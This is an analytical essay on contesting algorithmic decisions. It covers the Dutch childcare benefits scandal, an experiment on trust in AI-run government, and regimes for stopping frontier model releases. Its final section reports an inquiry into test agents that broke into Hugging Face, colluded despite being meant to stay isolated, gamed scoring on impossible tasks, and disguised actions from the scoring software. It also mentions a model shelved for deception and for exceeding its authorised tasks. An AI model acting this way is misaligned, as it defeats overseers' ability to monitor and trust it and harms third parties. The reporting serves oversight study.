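A caseworker could resolve the case here by checking her papers, but he sees a high score without the reasons for it, and his office treats small errors as signs of fraud. He asks for a year of contracts, invoices and bank statements. She can prove payment of only €1,500 of her share, and he stops the benefit without asking for the missing proof. The government now counts both overly broad document requests and failure to ask for missing information as signs of biased treatment, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

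The next year she receives a demand for the full €10,000. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove the whole contribution lost the whole benefit. If they had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed about €417. Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually ruled out an affordable payment plan.

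When a parent objected, the benefits office itself reviewed the objection and applied the same rule. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of the office's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. Palmen became the state secretary in charge of compensation in December 2024, according to DutchNews' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

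The mother then goes to court, and her case reaches the Council of State, the highest administrative court, early in 2019. She loses, because the court has accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. It abandoned that reading in October 2019, so the same appeal a year later might have saved her more than €9,500. The court later apologised to the victims.

The national ombudsman could not help her either. In August 2017 he published a report on 232 families and concluded that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. But an ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the first of those families did not receive compensation until the end of 2019.

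The data protection authority had stronger powers but at first accepted what the tax authority told it. In April and July 2017, it received tip-offs about the use of nationality. The tax authority replied that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It corrected these statements only in April 2019, the same month that the data protection authority's staff first visited the office and examined its systems. The American aviation regulator had made a similar mistake when it relied on Boeing's outdated description of MCAS.

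Parliament had passed the law and demanded strict enforcement, so its members had reason to doubt parents who complained. When some members asked questions, ministers gave incomplete answers.

### What a right to challenge decisions requires

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The mother formally had this ability at every stage, but she did not know why the office suspected her, and the people who reviewed her case applied the rule that had caused the harm. She also needed a pause in debt collection, because she could lose her home during the two years it took to win an appeal.

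Even a good appeal system would probably have missed the discrimination. The mother could not tell from her own file that Dutch parents with similar papers had escaped a check. Only somebody able to compare thousands of files could see that. Individual appeals therefore need to be combined with outside audits of how an agency selects people, and auditors should examine the system themselves instead of relying on the agency's description of it.

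### Who exposed the errors

Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, collected evidence for years. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept questioning ministers. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published their findings, and in May 2019 they reported on the use of dual nationality in fraud checks, according to DutchNews' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019).

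An advisory committee concluded that the benefits office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised officials, ministers, parliament and judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. His party won the most seats in the election two months later, and he also led the next government.

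The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled, according to the news agency AP (2022). These fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, so they probably did more to establish the facts than to deter officials.

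Parliament also added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, and the government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. People affected by such systems will be able to ask what part the AI played in a decision, but these rules do not apply yet.

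A register also depends on agencies disclosing their systems, which the tax authority failed to do in 2017. In January 2026 the government was still reporting to parliament on the consequences of another tax-office risk model, which had produced spreadsheets based on nationality and postcode (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Amnesty International (2026) also describes government risk profiling outside the Netherlands, in Danish benefit investigations and French residence permits.

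### How far compensation has got

Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. The average after a full assessment is about €40,400, according to the official answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was this basic compensation.

The government had finished nearly all the full assessments by then, but the operation has repeated some faults of the original scandal. The first quick check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of the total. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, or 79%. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments were no longer an effective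 incentive for the office to decide faster. Judges enforced the parents' right to a timely decision, but the office did not have a system that could handle so many cases.

Parents who lost more than the basic payment covers can claim for further damage, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. In 2025, a committee warned that full recovery could take 15 to 20 years, as reported in NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). The government has since opened faster routes and wants to finish by the end of 2027. One route, run by a foundation, handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

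Some of the worst harm is also the hardest to put right. Authorities took some of the victims' children into care. The government had promised to review those files, but in September 2026 it emerged that the review would not go ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

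In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The ministry told the paper that the government had thought its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter (NL Times (2026)). Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete, arguing that a record of a letter being sent does not show how the office treated the parent. She refused to reopen the cases.

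If NRC is right, the mistake cost at least €600 million. Believing the parents was still a reasonable way to start, because the state had harmed them by demanding perfect paperwork. But every doubtful claim also took up staff time that parents with serious losses needed.

### An experiment on AI in public offices

The scandal involved old software and much human judgement. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people might react if AI took over more of this work. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

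Each participant read three short descriptions, or vignettes, in random order. One was about checking tax returns, one about approving welfare benefits and one about assessing risk for bail decisions. For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions. The first described the work as done by people, with delays and mistakes. The second described AI doing it faster and more consistently, so that welfare claims took days instead of weeks. The other three included the same benefits but added a warning:

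- The state had lost the staff and skills to work without the AI.
- People could hardly challenge its decisions.
- Nobody could see how it reached them.

After each vignette, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
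| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, hard to reverse | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, hard to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations, but also increased the sense of losing control by 0.25 standard deviations. The warnings lowered trust by about half a point compared with the human version. They had a larger effect on the sense of losing control, which rose by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45% in the human version to 82% when the AI was hard to reverse. After reading a warning, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

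Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as robust across all three subjects, but the welfare results are weaker. There, trust clearly fell only in response to the warning that nobody could understand the decisions. The other two warnings reduced trust by amounts small enough to be due to chance, although all three strongly increased the sense of losing control.

The experiment also cannot show which warning mattered most. In an earlier test with 301 people, each warning made participants think decisions were harder to challenge, even when it was about something else. The wording was also strong, with one vignette describing "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". More importantly, no version described human officials whose decisions people could not understand or challenge. Dutch parents faced such decisions, which might have lowered trust just as much without any AI.

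Reading a vignette is also very different from receiving a demand for €10,000. The participants had no money at stake and no children to support, and they answered immediately. A real applicant may never learn that a model selected her, and her trust may depend on whether an official corrects the mistake within a week or defends it for years. Researchers could study this by following benefit applicants and comparing trust among those whose appeals succeed quickly with trust among those who wait.

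## Who can release or stop a frontier AI model

The Dutch parents could at least challenge a decision in court. People exposed to a frontier model usually have no such decision to challenge, because the company that built the model decides whether to release it. The American government can interrupt a release, but its legal authority to do so is doubtful. The European Commission has had clear powers to restrict models only since August 2026. California can punish a company for misleading the public about a model's dangers, but it cannot stop a release.

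### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

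At OpenAI, staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities. If the model may have reached a capability threshold, they write a second report on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides. A board committee can overrule that decision. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release.

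Anthropic's 2024 policy required the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" to decide together. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

These procedures depend on judgement at every step. If a model breaks into 12 of 20 simulated computer networks, somebody still has to decide whether that makes real attacks substantially easier and whether the filters would stop a determined criminal. The people who decide work for a company that wants to sell the model. Boeing's engineers were in a similar position when they certified the 737 MAX, but they were at least acting for a regulator that had written the rules.

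A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than that competitor.

### Evidence for and against self-regulation

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that stopping Anthropic's model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company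 to regular public reports on risk.

Kaplan's argument has some force, because if a careful company pauses and a careless one does not, the world may get the same capability with weaker safeguards. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was making a pause more damaging to its business, and it did not need permission from anyone outside the company to do so.

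In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, although no regulator had ordered it to. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

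OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI to tell them whether the successor met the same standard.

Anthropic has also held back a model voluntarily. It first gave Mythos only to selected users because of the model's hacking abilities, then released a version with more safeguards, called Fable, to the public. Companies sometimes give up sales for safety when their leaders are convinced of the danger, but a voluntary framework cannot restrain a company if its leaders change their minds.

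### A voluntary American system

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

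The order does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by cutting off every customer. Politico reported that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

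The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published nothing that would let others judge how serious it was.

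According to Anthropic, the government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Early access was not enough to prevent a sudden withdrawal, because the two sides had not agreed beforehand what result would make the model too dangerous. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Amazon apparently supplied the jailbreak report, and calls the outcome an arbitrary form of licensing after release.

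The legal basis was weak too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Export law also restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, but people who use Fable receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or source code.

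The department could argue that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This argument is doubtful, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, because the department's rules do not normally treat potential access to a technology as a release. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July and promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release.

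By then, OpenAI had accepted a restriction without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

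The Center for American Progress, which usually supports Democrats, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. They are right about the effect, because a developer that has seen two of Anthropic's models disappear overnight has good reason to treat a request as an order.

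Stopping a model quickly can be sensible, since a pause of less than three weeks is easier to undo than a large cyberattack. But when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX, it had clear authority to do so and stated its evidence.

### What the secret framework covers

The administration completed the details of its voluntary framework in August but did not publish them. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies saw a draft at the White House, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore do not know for certain which models it covers or whether a developer may also share those models with foreign governments.

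Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details of the framework from people who had been briefed. Developers would share a nearly finished model, and the government would keep it in a secure environment and log who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The framework applies to models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.

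Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review may last and how to contest the result. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the coverage threshold was also classified. The order does not classify the rest of the framework.

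The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because a developer cannot withdraw an open model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The name follows an order to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

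The task force soon said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. But a president cannot give a task force new powers over private companies without a supporting law, so the task force has to rely on the powers of its member agencies.

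### How independent the federal testing centre is

The Commerce Department has a centre for testing advanced models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It cannot approve or block a model, but its findings can influence officials who put pressure on developers. It should therefore be independent enough to report a danger that a company wants to hide, and to contradict a White House that exaggerates or ignores one.

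| Condition | CAISSI in late 2026 | What would make it more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government hired and fired a director within days in April; the next resigned after a few months, and an acting director has led it since | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons |
| Budget | $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's | Several years of funding set by Congress |
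| Access | Developers provide models voluntarily | A legal right to test models before release |
| Right to publish | It has stopped publishing its reports | A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for security |

Most of these facts come from an Associated Press investigation in November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

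Supporters of the change argue that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That is a reasonable argument for sending the centre's results to the White House quickly, but a poor one for letting the White House supervise the people who produce them, particularly when the same officials also help decide whether a company may launch a model.

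No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's findings. But the centre no longer publishes them, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still publishes its inspection results, even though the president has weakened its independence.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

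The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require new safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

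A developer has the right to respond before the Commission decides, and can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before its models went offline in June. But the European process is slower, and the developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch. The Commission also has no power over a launch outside the EU, so a developer could keep its model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere.

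The Commission is not a fully independent overseer either. Its AI Office belongs to the department that also promotes a European AI industry, and combining oversight with promotion caused problems at the Atomic Energy Commission and in Japan before Fukushima. The AI Act reduces this conflict by creating a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to a dangerous model. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be an early sign of how willing it is to use its powers.

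### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure than on requiring developers to get permission to release models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers that learn to train capable models with less computing power could fall outside the law.

A covered company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

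The law therefore gives some legal force to promises that were once purely voluntary, but the company still writes them and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who work on the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules reduce the fear that would keep an AI engineer from reporting a problem, but the protection from punishment is aimed at safety staff and may not cover a colleague on another team who notices the same danger.

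*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and then checks what they say. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office.

The case for gathering evidence is strong when the technology changes this quickly, and New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. The means of checking that evidence are less developed. The Carnegie report says California needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will mostly be checking a company's statements against each other.

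### Competing proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would replace this improvised system, but they disagree about who should have to prove what.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The government would not first have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

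Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The company had argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

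The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

Anthropic's standard of proof seems too high for a short delay. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a company and its customers $200 million and has a 2% chance of preventing a cyberattack that would do $20 billion of damage. The delay would prevent an expected $400 million of damage, twice its cost. Yet a judge could hardly call a 2% chance of an attack at some unknown date an imminent catastrophe.

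A low standard is also dangerous, because officials could invent the 2%. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving a favoured company's model while holding back a competitor's, or giving one political party early access before an election. Congress could reduce both problems by letting officials briefly suspend a model on modest evidence if they publish their reasons. Because longer delays are more expensive, the suspension would end automatically unless a judge found stronger evidence to extend it.

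### A dangerous capability a week before launch

Suppose a San Francisco developer plans to launch a model on 14 December 2026. On 7 December, a test shows that the model can break into simulated hospital networks without expert help, which no earlier version could do. The company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, sells in Europe, has signed the EU's code of practice and has a framework like OpenAI's.

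| Regime | Who must be told before launch | Who may stop the launch | Who can appeal | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The internal safety group and the chief executive | The chief executive or the board's committee | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| US government | Nobody, unless the company has agreed to tell officials | The Commerce Department might try, using export controls | The company could sue, on narrow grounds | Perhaps nothing |
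| European Union | The Commission, which should get a safety report by launch day | The Commission, within the EU and probably only after launch | The company, in the EU's courts | A summary of the safety report, if safety requires one |
| California | Nobody | Nobody | There is no decision to appeal against, though the company can contest a fine | A summary of the risk assessment on launch day |

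The company's safety group has a week to repeat the test and find out whether the filters would stop a real attacker. If it recommends a delay, the chief executive can disagree, and the board's committee can then overrule him. If the company cancels the launch, it may never have to explain why. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's problems from a newspaper report and the company's comments on it.

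Federal officials may already have had a nearly finished copy of the model for several weeks and found the same problem through their own testing. If they only ask for a delay, there may be no formal decision for a court to review. If the Commerce Department sends a letter like the one of 12 June, the company can argue that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, but Congress has exempted export controls from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The outcome might differ for a biological danger, because the executive order's test covers only hacking, while the unpublished framework apparently refers to national security risks in general.

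In Europe, the company has to include the finding in its safety report and reduce the risk before selling the model. The Commission would struggle to read the report, test the model and hear the company's response within a week. It would more likely demand changes after the launch, when criminals might already have had access to the model.

California's attorney general could sue if the company launched the model in breach of its published framework. But the company might rewrite the framework on 11 December, launch three days later and wait until 10 January to publish the change and the reasons for it. A test result alone does not count as a reportable incident, so before the launch the state might hear about the danger only from an employee who used the whistleblower protection.

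The company could also choose a limited release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, which could help them find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. A small hospital would still need staff to make the repairs in time, and someone would have to choose which hospitals got access first.

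None of the four regimes gives a hospital that an attacker could target using the model the right to be warned, to ask for a delay or to appeal against the launch. EU law lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office if the model's developer breaks the rules, but a hospital that does not use the model has no such right.

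## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had no say in that test, just as a hospital has no say in the launch of a model that criminals could use against it.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to report it. No American AI law required an outside investigation. OpenAI chose to let three outside researchers examine its records, and they published their findings on 26 August.

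### What the outside researchers could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

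*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry for which OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spent six days there in total and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They started with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and by the last visit had about 1,300, which covered the great majority of the relevant activity. If the inquiry had ended after two days, its conclusions would have been based on about a fifth of those transcripts.

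In late July the public still did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The inquiry found that some had, with disguised actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were small experiments, and the disguises seemed intended to fool the software that scored the test, not the people running it.

The inquiry also found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers.

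In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed the questions outsiders needed answered. The inquiry answered several about the agents but almost none about the company.

| Question | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| What had OpenAI told the agents to do? | To complete each task by one specified method, with a warning that other methods would fail |
| Had OpenAI weakened the models' safeguards? | It had switched off the hacking filters on the publicly available model, and it withheld some details about the training and use of the other |
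| Did the agents conceal their actions? | Some did |
| When did OpenAI notice, and how quickly did it respond? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Should earlier incidents have warned OpenAI? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Yet OpenAI had said at a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

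OpenAI added one of the seven questions, which asked whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The design did contribute, because 30% to 40% of the tasks, by the test creators' estimate, are impossible to complete by the permitted method, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That finding is useful to people who design such tests, but the agreement did not include the matching question of whether the safeguards around the test had contributed.

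### An OpenAI model read most of the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on this OpenAI model.

One of those assistants missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One assistant failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers did not catch any assistant lying, but they could not rule it out.

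They could not have studied so much material in the time available without AI. A second analysis with another developer's model would still have been a useful check, because a different model would probably make different mistakes. OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read confidential transcripts, and it might have agreed only if the model ran on computers where the competitor could not see them.

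### Whether the inquiry was independent

The researchers can reasonably be called independent. They took no fee, set out the weaknesses of their work at length, and stand by their conclusions. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions.

OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

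Like the federal testing centre, this inquiry can be judged on funding, appointment, access and the right to publish. It largely met the condition on funding and failed the other three. The researchers were outsiders with their own views, but OpenAI controlled the inquiry's limits.

Cruise and General Motors paid for the investigation of Cruise's driverless taxi accident, but the lawyers examined what managers had decided to tell officials. Wijk and colleagues were more financially independent, but their subject was much narrower. Whoever sets an inquiry's questions may therefore influence it more than whoever pays for it.

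It was reasonable for the researchers to care about OpenAI's goodwill, because METR has no legal right to enter an AI company. If it embarrasses one developer, the next may refuse to let it in. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh that risk when deciding what to publish.

### Why mandatory reporting did little

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a senior official there, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

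The law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the developer was not deliberately testing for that behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet parts of this definition but doubted that it met all of them. The inquiry's evidence that agents had disguised their actions came out 16 days after Snow spoke. That evidence might not have changed the answer, because the disguises were minor and aimed at scoring software. But the law requires a developer to judge deception and catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though the report is supposed to help the government judge them.

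OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that lawmakers defined the term for finished AI products before they added rules for the models inside them. The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches.

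It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to unreleased models. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. It released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural reason for a report, so a similar attack by internal models alone might go unreported.

| | California | European Union |
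|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm on a catastrophic scale; or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or, under the guidelines, a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
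| Later reports | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Outside investigation | Not required | Not required |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; the state may pass reports to other parts of government | The Commission may share information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), reports under the code should also give the root cause of an incident and the steps taken to correct it. California's SB 53 requires much less. According to its text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model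 internally.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It uses the same definition of an incident as California's, so a developer in OpenAI's position might still not have to report anything.

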